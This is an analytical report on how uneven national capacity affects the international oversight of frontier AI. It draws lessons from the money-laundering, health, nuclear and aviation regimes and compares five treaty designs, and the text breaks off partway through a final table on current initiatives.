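Suppose three host states must each inspect the training of frontier models on their territory, and each succeeds with probability 0.8. If their results are independent, so that one state's success makes another's neither more nor less likely:

chance that all three succeed = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Each inspector looks fairly reliable, but the chance that at least one of them fails is about half. Better regulators in the other 190 countries would not change that. If a fourth country hosted training and its inspectors succeeded with probability 0.3, the chance that all four succeed would fall from about 0.5 to 0.15.

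Incident detection works differently. Suppose a fault in a popular AI system appears in ten countries, and each country detects its local incident with probability 0.17. If the results are independent:

chance that at least one country detects it = 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

Ten poor detectors together do slightly better than a single good one with a success rate of 0.8. That is an argument for building modest capacity in many countries, provided that the countries don't all fail for the same reason. The next table keeps the average at 0.17 but changes how the probabilities are distributed or linked:

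| Assumption | At least one country detects the fault |
|---|---|
| All ten have a probability of 0.17, independently | 0.84 |
| One has 0.8 and the other nine have 0.1, independently | 0.92 |
| Half of all faults are invisible to everyone, and each country independently detects the rest with probability 0.34 | 0.49 |
| All ten rely on the same source and succeed or fail together | 0.17 |

Uneven capacity is no disadvantage here if the fault reaches the country that is good at detecting them. But if the fault appears only in a language spoken in ten countries with weak capacity, each with an independent 0.1 probability of detecting it, the probability that at least one does is about 0.65.

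Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Governments that all take their figures from the same English-language news database will tend to miss the same incidents. Local complaint lines would add more coverage, because each one could catch incidents that the database misses. An agent that a developer runs internally might still go undetected by all of these sources, as the Medicare breach nearly did.

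A country that detects the fault also has to warn the others. If it does so only half the time, the first figure in the table falls from 0.84 to 0.59.

The chance that all three host states succeed depends on how their outcomes are linked. It is 0.51 if the outcomes are independent, and rises to 0.8 if the states always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they use the same tests. But if strict inspection in two states pushes risky work into the third (the haven problem), success in one place makes failure elsewhere more likely. In the worst case, no two states fail at the same time, and the chance that all three succeed falls to 1 − (3 × 0.2), or 0.4.

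### Havens and blind spots

Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move their activities to places with lighter rules. Weak regulation alone would not attract a frontier developer, which also needs chips, electricity and skilled staff. Moving would also do little to avoid rules on sales, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Rules on training are easier to avoid by moving, since they usually depend on where the company or its computers are. The most likely havens are therefore countries with plenty of computing power and little oversight, rather than the many countries that lack both.

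The trade in AI chips provides some evidence that other countries can weaken a host state's rules. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling worth more than US$3 billion. Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

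In a separate report, Epoch AI estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China by all routes by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low figure would mean large-scale evasion of a rule made by the most powerful host state.

The smuggling supports the spillover view, though it doesn't show that weak capacity was the cause. A country's customs officers might be able to inspect shipments but have little reason to enforce another government's policy. Training would do little to change that. The case also concerns chips rather than developers, who would have to move people and businesses.

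Open-weight models are a stronger reason to care about national capacity in every country. The UK's AI Security Institute found that good open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. A criminal can then run the model in whichever country is least likely to notice and use it to attack other countries, including those with excellent inspectors.

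Even so, host states have the best chance to act before a release. Both open-weight models in that comparison came from Chinese companies, and a Kenyan regulator could not have delayed either of them. After a release, every country has to protect its own hospitals, banks and ministries. The gap of several months gives countries some time to prepare, but only if the states that test closed models tell the others which capabilities to expect.

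### When paper oversight does harm

A fake regulator does more harm than a missing one only if somebody relies on it. In the earlier example of three host states, imagine that the third has an impressive inspection law but its inspectors succeed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8. The other two governments think the chance that all three succeed is 0.51, but it is really 0.06. If they knew this, they could press for better inspections or run their own tests on the third state's models, but they see no reason to do either while they trust its inspectors.

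A similar mistake by one of the ten countries trying to detect a fault would be less serious, because the other nine would still be looking. The mistake would matter more if the other nine stopped looking because they expected that country to warn them. False assurance is therefore most dangerous where others cannot easily do the missing work themselves.

There is plenty of evidence that rules go unused, but much less that unused rules make people worse off. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises an index that found 55 countries had frameworks on children's rights in AI, but only 27 of those countries showed evidence of implementing them. To show harm, researchers would need to find, for example, schools that bought an unsafe product because they believed the government had checked it.

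Some governments pay for products that make a foreign AI system look nationally controlled. Song and colleagues describe how technology companies sell these products, such as local data centres and legal arrangements, as "sovereignty as a service". They argue that the products can deepen a country's dependence on the supplier. A government that buys them has less money for engineers or regulators and, if it becomes more dependent, is in a weaker position to demand changes later.

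The argument about wasted officials is plausible for small administrations. Bangladesh plans seven new bodies, which would compete for the same few AI specialists and would each need managers, premises and annual reports. The specialists would then have less time to examine AI systems. This would mostly harm Bangladesh itself, unless it also had a task that others depended on.

The concentration view therefore best fits efforts to control frontier training today, while the spillover view best fits open-weight models and local harm. The false assurance view applies to both, because governments that go by the number of laws or institutes could end up relying on work that nobody is doing.

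### Who gets a say

Even if the host states inspected every frontier model perfectly, people elsewhere could object that they had no say in decisions that affect them. Legitimacy in this sense is separate from effectiveness. A country can have a strong claim to be heard even if it has no model testers. However, a meeting of every country may not lead to any inspections.

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a presentation of its 2024 report, shows that 118 of 193 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

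Only seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all of them. This partly reflects the choice of initiatives as well as exclusion, since two came from the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot simply join. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, as a footnote in the UN AI Advisory Body's report explains. Nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations, so not all of them were marginal to AI.

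The most useful addition to the count is the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, part of the same series as the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Its published list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Costa Rica and Guatemala, which makes 89 countries.

The UN body's regional results give a minimum for how many of the 118 joined. In Africa, for example, only six countries were party to any of the seven initiatives, but 12 endorsed the declaration, so at least six of those 12 must be newcomers.

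| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven in 2024 | Endorsed in New Delhi | Newcomers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 24 | 14 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 89 | 24 |

With the New Delhi declaration included, at most 94 countries are party to none of the eight initiatives. The true number is slightly lower, because some countries already involved, such as Argentina and South Africa, did not endorse the declaration. The share of countries left out has fallen from 61 percent to less than half, but it still includes most African countries.

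Endorsing the declaration also required very little of governments. It does not oblige them to inspect models or report incidents, and they mostly "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and guides. That may help explain why the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse it.

The main legally binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to RPC's *AI Regulation Globally* (2026). Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. If some of its members were outside the other initiatives, the number of countries that belong to none would fall further.

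The UN now offers every member a place to discuss AI. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes discussions about the risks of the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which also notes China's ambition to build alternative institutions.

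More seats could improve oversight indirectly. Blomquist and colleagues expect some developing countries to see safety requirements as a barrier to growth, as many saw emissions limits. Governments that help write the requirements may be more willing to enforce them and share incident reports. But each new forum also needs delegates who understand the subject, and in a small country these may be the same people who would otherwise answer complaints or check the government's own systems.

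## What other international regimes show about uneven capacity

Criminals' money, viruses, nuclear material and airliners all cross borders, and governments have created an international regime for each, meaning a set of shared rules and an organisation that administers them. All four regimes include rich and poor states, so their organisations have decades of experience with members that cannot follow the rules.

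| Regime | What states must do | Who checks | What happens to weak states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Pass laws against dirty money and enforce them | Experts from other governments | Public listing, which makes foreign banks wary |
| Health emergencies | Detect, report and respond to outbreaks | The state itself, plus outside experts if it invites them | Advice and some aid, but no penalty |
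| Nuclear safeguards | Account for nuclear material and admit inspectors | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Lighter duties if they have little material |
| Aviation safety | License and supervise airlines, pilots and aircraft | The International Civil Aviation Organization | A public warning, after which other states may restrict their airlines |

### Two grades for every country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, writes the standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed to following them.

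Experts from several governments review each country and give it two sets of grades. For technical compliance, they check whether its laws and regulations contain what FATF's 40 recommendations require. For effectiveness, they judge how far it has achieved 11 results, such as understanding its own risks and supervising its banks. FATF explains in a guide to the method that the country has to demonstrate that its system works, so good laws alone won't earn it a good grade for effectiveness.

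FATF (2022) published totals for the 120 jurisdictions that reviewers had covered by the end of 2021. The figures appear to be the average share of grades in the top two of four levels:

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The two groups had fairly similar laws, but FATF members, which include most of the large financial centres, were about three times as likely to get a good grade for results. Results were especially poor for rules on who really owns a company, which are meant to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. Fifty-two percent of the jurisdictions had adequate laws on this, and 9 percent applied them effectively.

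Part of the gap between the two sets of grades comes from how FATF keeps its records. When a country improves its laws after a review, its technical grades can rise, but the effectiveness grades in these totals date from the original review. On the recommendation about assessing risk, 51 percent of jurisdictions passed at first and 75 percent after updates, while about 34 percent had passed on understanding and managing risk in practice. The updates therefore widened that gap from 17 points to 41. Some countries that improved their laws may also have improved their practice, but these totals would not include that improvement.

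The totals are also several years old. NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of FATF's 2024–25 annual report, puts technical compliance above 75 percent in all major areas but gives no matching figure for effectiveness.

Many countries evidently prepared only when a review was approaching. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their risk assessment in the year before the reviewers arrived, and for more than half it was their first. This left little time to act on the findings, but without the reviews these countries might not have assessed their risks at all.

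Rich countries can also have good laws and weak results. In December 2025, Belgium received passing grades on 33 of the 40 FATF recommendations but only "moderate", the second-lowest grade, on nine of the 11 results, according to ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025).

### Why poorer states adopted the rules

Many developing countries adopted these rules although they had little money laundering to stop. In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientist Jason Sharman pointed to the threat of blacklisting, imitation of other states, and competition for foreign business. In his 2011 book *The Money Laundry*, he argued that the rules had become "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have", and that their effectiveness did not explain their spread. This resembles isomorphic mimicry, though fear of blacklisting is a practical reason to pass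 even a law that does little about crime.

FATF can put a country with poor grades on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. It also has a blacklist, and asks other countries to take precautions against those on it. In October 2026 the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

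Two IMF economists, Kida and Paetzold, estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that money flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF grey-listed it. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. By 2022, FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 had made enough changes to leave the process.

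It is less clear how well leaving the list reflects a country's practice. To leave, a country must complete all or nearly all of an agreed action plan, which can include real enforcement. But FATF removed the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the grey list in October 2026, less than a year after *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) ranked it among the three riskiest of 177 jurisdictions. Both judgements can be right, because the index also covers corruption, press freedom and the courts, which an action plan may barely cover.

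Since October 2024, FATF has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors when deciding whom to review for listing. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. This reduces the pressure on their governments to build an elaborate system they can't run.

A grey list for AI would have much less force in most countries than FATF's does, because nearly every country needs foreign banks but few export AI systems that foreigners could refuse to buy. The states that matter most would also be the hardest to punish. FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for company ownership in 2016, but it did not go on the grey list. The reviews are also slow. FATF took from 2014 to 2026 to publish the reports under its previous method, and in that time AI went from recognising pictures to proving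 open mathematical conjectures.

### Disease outbreaks and self-assessment

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require nearly every country to be able to detect a dangerous outbreak and assess it within 48 hours. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the country must be able to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within a further 24 hours. To do this, countries need laboratories, trained staff, emergency plans and a contact point that is always open. They had until 2012 to build these capacities, and many then received an extension. By late 2014, only 64 had told the WHO that they had done so.

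Countries must score their own capacities every year. Governments have a reason to inflate their scores, although those hoping for aid may prefer low ones. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 led the WHO and its partners to add the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts visit a country and agree on scores with national officials. The evaluation is voluntary, and more than 100 countries have gone through it.

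COVID-19 was an unusually large test of whether such scores predicted how well countries would handle an outbreak. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking that measured many of the same capacities, had placed the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. Both then had very high death tolls.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) estimated infections and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries up to September 2021, then adjusted for factors such as age and income. Countries' scores on the preparedness index and external evaluations had no meaningful link with either measure. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

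Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about the index. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The age adjustment matters because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Excess deaths allow a fairer comparison than reported COVID-19 deaths because countries with good laboratories detect more of their COVID-19 deaths.

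Some of the second study's researchers had helped create the index, so they had an interest in the result. Excess deaths are also partly guesswork in countries that don't register every death. Even if the link is real, high scores may mainly identify rich countries. The scores probably measured something useful, but they could not measure whether leaders would act on their experts' advice or people would follow it.

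A country can also suffer for reporting honestly under the regime. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that expects bans like these may hesitate to report the next variant. A country that reports a serious AI incident could suffer similarly if investors or customers leave.

The comparison with AI is fairly good in that a virus and an open-weight model can both spread beyond anyone's control. But evidence about AI is much harder to get, because a doctor can send a patient's sample to a public laboratory, whereas the transcript of an AI agent usually belongs to the developer. Outbreaks also make people visibly ill, while an agent can break into a server unnoticed.

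### Nuclear inspectors who work for everyone

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections that few of its members could conduct alone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the agency verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. A small country that employs no nuclear physicists can therefore still benefit from skilled inspections in other countries.

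The International Atomic Energy Agency still depends on the states it inspects, which must keep accounts of their nuclear material, report changes, describe their facilities and let inspectors in. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. But the agency can't force its way into a building. After Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left the country.

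Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The inspections worked as designed, but they relied on Iraq's declaration being complete. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have one in force, but states can refuse it.

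About 100 states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which suspends most of the usual safeguards duties. The protocol spares a country with no reactor the cost of a full system to account for nuclear material, and lets inspectors spend their time where the material is. But a state can qualify with up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough raw material for one bomb.

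Under the original version, a state did not have to give the agency an initial report on its material, and inspectors had no right to make routine visits, so the agency could not check whether the state qualified for the lighter treatment. In 2005 the board restored the reporting requirement and the right to inspect, and closed the protocol to states that have or plan a nuclear facility. But each state had to accept the change, and some kept the old version for years. Saudi Arabia still had it while building its first research reactor, and asked to give it up only in 2024.

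AI models are much harder to count than uranium because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stolen uranium leaves a measurable shortfall. A uranium enrichment plant also takes years to build, while a developer can release a better model a few months after the last one. AI chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, though the same chips can also run harmless programs.

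The nuclear regime is also least strict with the most capable states, which an AI regime would need to inspect most closely. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. If the states that host frontier AI got the same exemption, inspectors would spend most of their time in countries with little frontier AI to inspect.

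### Airlines that other countries can turn away

An airliner from a badly supervised airline can crash in any country it flies to. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, must therefore have aviation laws, a regulator and enough qualified inspectors to check their airlines, pilots and aircraft. ICAO has audited how well states do this since 1999. Its auditors examine licences and inspection records as well as the rules, and check whether the regulator makes airlines correct faults. ICAO publishes a score for each audited state.

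If auditors find an immediate danger, such as a regulator that certifies airlines without examining them properly, ICAO can declare a significant safety concern. It warns the other members, and publishes the warning if the state does not fix the problem quickly. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can refuse it entry. The United States and the EU also make their own assessments, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it has banned.

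ICAO made such a finding about Thailand in 2015. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered its own rating of Thailand's oversight. Tourism is a large part of the Thai economy, so the government had a strong reason to respond. It created a new civil aviation authority, which re-examined the airlines flying abroad and issued new certificates to those that passed. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The problem was how the old regulator had certified its airlines, so a new law would not have been enough to fix it.

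Countries that can't afford enough inspectors can share them. Six small states in the Eastern Caribbean have a joint aviation regulator, and the Pacific Aviation Safety Office sends inspectors to island states that would struggle to keep specialists busy all year. The East African Community has an agency that helps its members use each other's inspectors. Sharing does not guarantee quality, though. In 2020 the United States downgraded the Eastern Caribbean regulator for failing to meet ICAO standards, which affected all six states.

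In aviation, as in AI, private companies make the products. Most countries rely on the manufacturer's home regulator to approve a new aircraft design, much as they would have to rely on a host state to inspect a frontier model. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had left much of the safety work to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and they could do so without understanding Boeing's software.

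A government would find it harder to block an AI model than to ground an aircraft. Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but a model can reach users over the internet, and anyone can run an open-weight one. Regulators usually spend years approving an aircraft design, which then changes slowly, whereas an AI developer could replace a model before an ICAO-style audit of its regulator was finished.

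### What kept practice close to the rules

Across the four regimes, Thailand is the clearest case of outsiders changing how a regulator does its job. The auditors examined the regulator's work as well as its laws, and other governments had the power and a selfish reason to act on the finding. This case shows how outside pressure can work, but one case can't show how often it does.

Financial pressure seems to change laws more than practice when there is no equally good check on results. Average technical compliance with FATF's standards rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent a decade later, but effectiveness was then 21 percent. Passing a law is the quickest way to satisfy a demand for progress because a reviewer can confirm the law by reading it.

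Grading laws and results separately stops good laws from hiding poor results, but so far there is little evidence that it closes the gap between the two. FATF now puts more weight on effectiveness and gives each reviewed country a list of actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). Countries have had too little time under the new method to show whether this works.

Researchers can also test what happens in practice without asking the government. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues asked 1,639 firms in 176 countries to set up a company without identifying the owner, which international standards prohibit. Some of the requests, chosen at random, mentioned the law or penalties. A substantial number of firms were willing to break the rules, and firms in the OECD's mostly rich member countries complied significantly less than firms in developing countries.

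This is a reason not to judge capacity by income. It also makes the higher grades FATF gives its mostly rich members harder to interpret, though the two measure different things. A government can have skilled financial investigators while the firms that sell companies to strangers ignore the rules.

Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) studied change over time by comparing new rules on company ownership with the answers to more than 12,000 requests for untraceable companies, made in 2011–12 and again in 2020–21. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested banks. They set up shell companies that looked either risky or innocent and asked for accounts, to see whether banks treated the risky ones more carefully, as they are supposed to. Governments can't prepare for such tests as easily as they can for a review with a published date.

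Regimes can also reduce the harm from uneven capacity by concentrating on the places that matter most. FATF tracks a group of jurisdictions that account for about 97 percent of the world market in cryptocurrencies and similar assets, and offers extra help to those with weak regulators. This is one of the closest parallels to AI, because the industry is private, moves quickly and can relocate. More jurisdictions have now assessed their risks, but Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) raises concerns about how effectively they use the assessments.

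Lighter duties for other states are safe only if someone can check that each state still qualifies. The old small quantities protocol failed on this point. A country with no AI data centres could build one within a few years, so any exemption would need a clear limit and a right to inspect the country before it exceeded that limit.

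## International designs that allow for uneven capacity

An international agreement on AI can't wait until every government has good inspectors, so its drafters have to assign the hard tasks to states or organisations that can do them and give other states duties they can manage. They can divide the work in at least five ways, from a deal between two governments to a set of duties for every UN member.

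### An agreement among host states

The few states that host frontier developers could agree to limit what those companies do and to inspect each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an ambitious agreement of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely.

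The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. The rules for training a new model would depend on how many calculations the training takes:

| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

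Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about US$500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, which is a reasonable figure for an H100:

time needed in seconds = calculations ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵)

A private cluster of 16 chips could therefore reach 10²² calculations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could easily train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a banned one.

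The main advantage of a small agreement is that skilled inspectors would go where the frontier models are, without waiting for other countries. Their job would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on hiding it. The paper covers how to detect cheating but not how to punish it.

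An agreement between only the United States and China would also not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the rules to apply everywhere, with access to AI infrastructure for countries that join and sanctions for some that refuse. Even weak states, which at first seem to have no part in this design, would eventually have to look for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

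### An inspectorate acting for all members

Many researchers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its members would share one team of experts, and states without engineers would have a vote on the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that such a proposal still has to specify what the inspectors would certify, what would prompt a closer look, and how the response would escalate. For example, inspectors might certify that a data centre had not exceeded a training limit, investigate an unexplained rise in its electricity use, and publish a finding if the operator would not explain it.

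*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI inspectorate would depend on states' consent and lack enforcement powers of its own, as the IAEA does. Consent may be even harder to get for AI, because the leading AI states are competing with each other, whereas the nuclear powers all want to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A host state might fear that inspectors would pass its companies' secrets to a rival.

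Cryptography may eventually help, because it can let a company prove a fact about its training without revealing everything else. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that one such method, as developed in earlier work, does not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

Even a strong right to inspect can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request "challenge inspections" of other members they suspect of cheating, but none has taken place. An AI inspectorate could similarly have a headquarters, a board and an impressive treaty without ever examining an unreleased model, which would be isomorphic mimicry on a global scale.

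### Certifying jurisdictions

An international body could instead inspect the regulators. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and other jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check both whether a jurisdiction had adopted minimum standards and whether it could enforce them. The proposal has three other main parts:

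- **Licences:** National regulators would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
- **Trade:** Certified states would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell them chips.
- **Help with monitoring:** A state without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The state would still impose any penalties.

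Governments often fail to punish states that break an agreement, because each hopes another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification. Punishment would then be automatic, and governments would have to act to avoid imposing it. Companies would deal with their own national regulator, which would reduce the risk of leaks to foreign rivals.

The threat, like the money-laundering grey list, would be weakest against the most powerful states. Few governments would ban American AI products that their hospitals, banks and software companies depend on. Trager and colleagues warn that the stricter version could collapse if even a few key markets withdrew.

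The organisation would also need regulators to agree on which models to license. Of the 17 middle-power jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces, according to Schwab and colleagues. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. Two countries could therefore pass laws on general-purpose AI that cover different models.

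### Regional bodies that pool evaluators

Neighbouring countries could set up a joint testing team, as some small states have done for aviation safety. If five countries each had five qualified officials and lent two, the team would have ten people, enough for some to specialise in hacking, medicine or a particular language. Each country would keep three officials to deal with complaints and enforcement.

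The EU's AI Office is the most developed regional regulator, but it has a large market and a binding law behind it. A regional team without either could test public products and open-weight models, but would need a developer's permission to examine a closed model in depth. Members might disagree about whether to act on its findings, especially if one of them hoped to attract the company concerned. All five countries could also miss any fault that the team missed.

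### Minimum duties for everyone, with assistance

Every state could accept a few basic duties, such as running a contact point, recording complaints and passing on reports of serious incidents. Host states would have extra duties, and richer countries would help poorer ones meet theirs.

This is closest to what developing countries have asked for at the UN. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from a coalition of developing countries, calls for long-term help for regulators, universities and public administrations rather than isolated training. It also insists on respect for national circumstances and sovereignty.

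Universal duties would bring in reports from places that a small group might never hear from. But the drafters could water the duties down until every government could accept them, or impose so many that weak states could not carry them out. Help for those states might also arrive late or not at all, even though the duties would apply from the start.

### What five qualified officials would have to do

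We can test the designs for premature load bearing by imagining a country with five officials who understand AI well enough to oversee it. The table lists the work they would probably do under each design, using Scher and colleagues' version of the host-state agreement.

| Design | Work for the five officials | Risk of overload | How the state could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state agreement | Help find clusters of more than 16 chips, control chip imports, receive inspectors | Low with few chips, high if smugglers use its ports | Ban large training runs but never look for any |
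| Inspectorate | Declare data centres, answer questions, accompany inspectors | Low with no data centres | Leave some sites out of the declaration |
| Certification | Write licensing rules, enforce them, block uncertified imports, prepare for assessment | High, even with outside help to monitor companies | Pass the laws just before the assessment and rarely use them |
| Regional body | Lend two people, send in reports, act on findings | Moderate, because the best testers may leave | Join but ignore the findings |
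| Minimum duties | Run a contact point, record complaints, report serious incidents | Low at first, but it rises with each new duty | File annual reports that nobody checks |

Even a modest duty, such as keeping a contact point open at all times, can be too much for a small team. Covering 168 hours a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. A team of five would have no one left for other work. A police or cybersecurity desk that is already open at night could take the calls instead and wake a member of the team if necessary.

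Certification would put the most strain on a small state. The organisation could monitor the state's companies, but to enforce the import ban, its officials would still have to find out which AI models are inside foreign phones, cars and medical devices. They would probably have to rely on importers' declarations, which could easily become another form of paper compliance. Trager and colleagues could reduce this burden by proposing that the full import ban apply only to large markets at first.

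Certification could still be good at exposing compliance that exists only on paper, because assessors are meant to look at outcomes as well as laws. It would work best if they tested the regulator without warning. The other designs would also need someone outside the government to check for hidden chips, missing declarations or unanswered complaints.

### A harmful model in Kenya

Suppose a Kenyan health company offers a Kiswahili chatbot built on a closed model that an American company trained. The chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, and several patients end up in hospital. Some of the answers below are inferences, because not all of the proposals cover a case like this.

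| Design | Who learns of it | Who may examine the model | Who can compel the developer to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state agreement | Kenyan hospitals, and the United States if someone tells it | American inspectors | The US government |
| Inspectorate | Kenyan officials, who tell the inspectorate | International inspectors, if the United States has agreed | The US government, perhaps under pressure from other members |
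| Certification | Kenyan officials, who tell the American regulator and the certifying body | The American regulator | The American regulator, with the country's certificate at risk if it does nothing |
| Regional body | The joint team, from reports in several countries | The joint team, through the public product or with the developer's permission | Nobody directly, but members could suspend the chatbot together |
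| Minimum duties | Kenya's contact point, which warns other states | Experts lent by another state, through the public product | The US government, if it accepts the duty |

Under every design, someone in Kenya first has to connect the patients' illness with the chatbot. Kenya may be able to stop the health company under its own laws, which would protect patients faster than any international procedure. The same fault may also affect other products built on the model, which is a harder problem.

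Scher and colleagues' agreement would do little to help with that, because its inspectors would look at chips and research rather than medical advice. A broader host-state agreement could cover the case, but the United States has no general law that lets it inspect frontier models or order repairs. Most of the remedies in the table would therefore need a new American law.

A regional body could put pressure on an AI developer. The East African Community has more than 300 million people, so if its members jointly suspended a developer's product, the company would lose more than if Kenya suspended it alone. A developer with few paying customers in the region might still not care.

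The answers would change if the model were open-weight. Engineers in Nairobi could examine it without permission, but the developer could not fix the health company's copy. The company would have to install a corrected version or stop using the model.

Under any of the five designs, Kenya would benefit if host states had to answer such a report by a fixed date. The answer might be disappointing, but Kenyan officials could show that they had asked. A small state could easily use this right, since one official could send the report.

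### Where current initiatives fit

No current initiative sends international inspectors to AI companies or certifies national regulators. The international testing network comes closest to pooling evaluators, though it isn't regional and its members still act separately. The main diplomatic efforts resemble the smallest and largest designs:

| Initiative | Closest design | Status in early December 2026 |
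|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Host-state agreement | Agreed in September, with a further exchange due in November |
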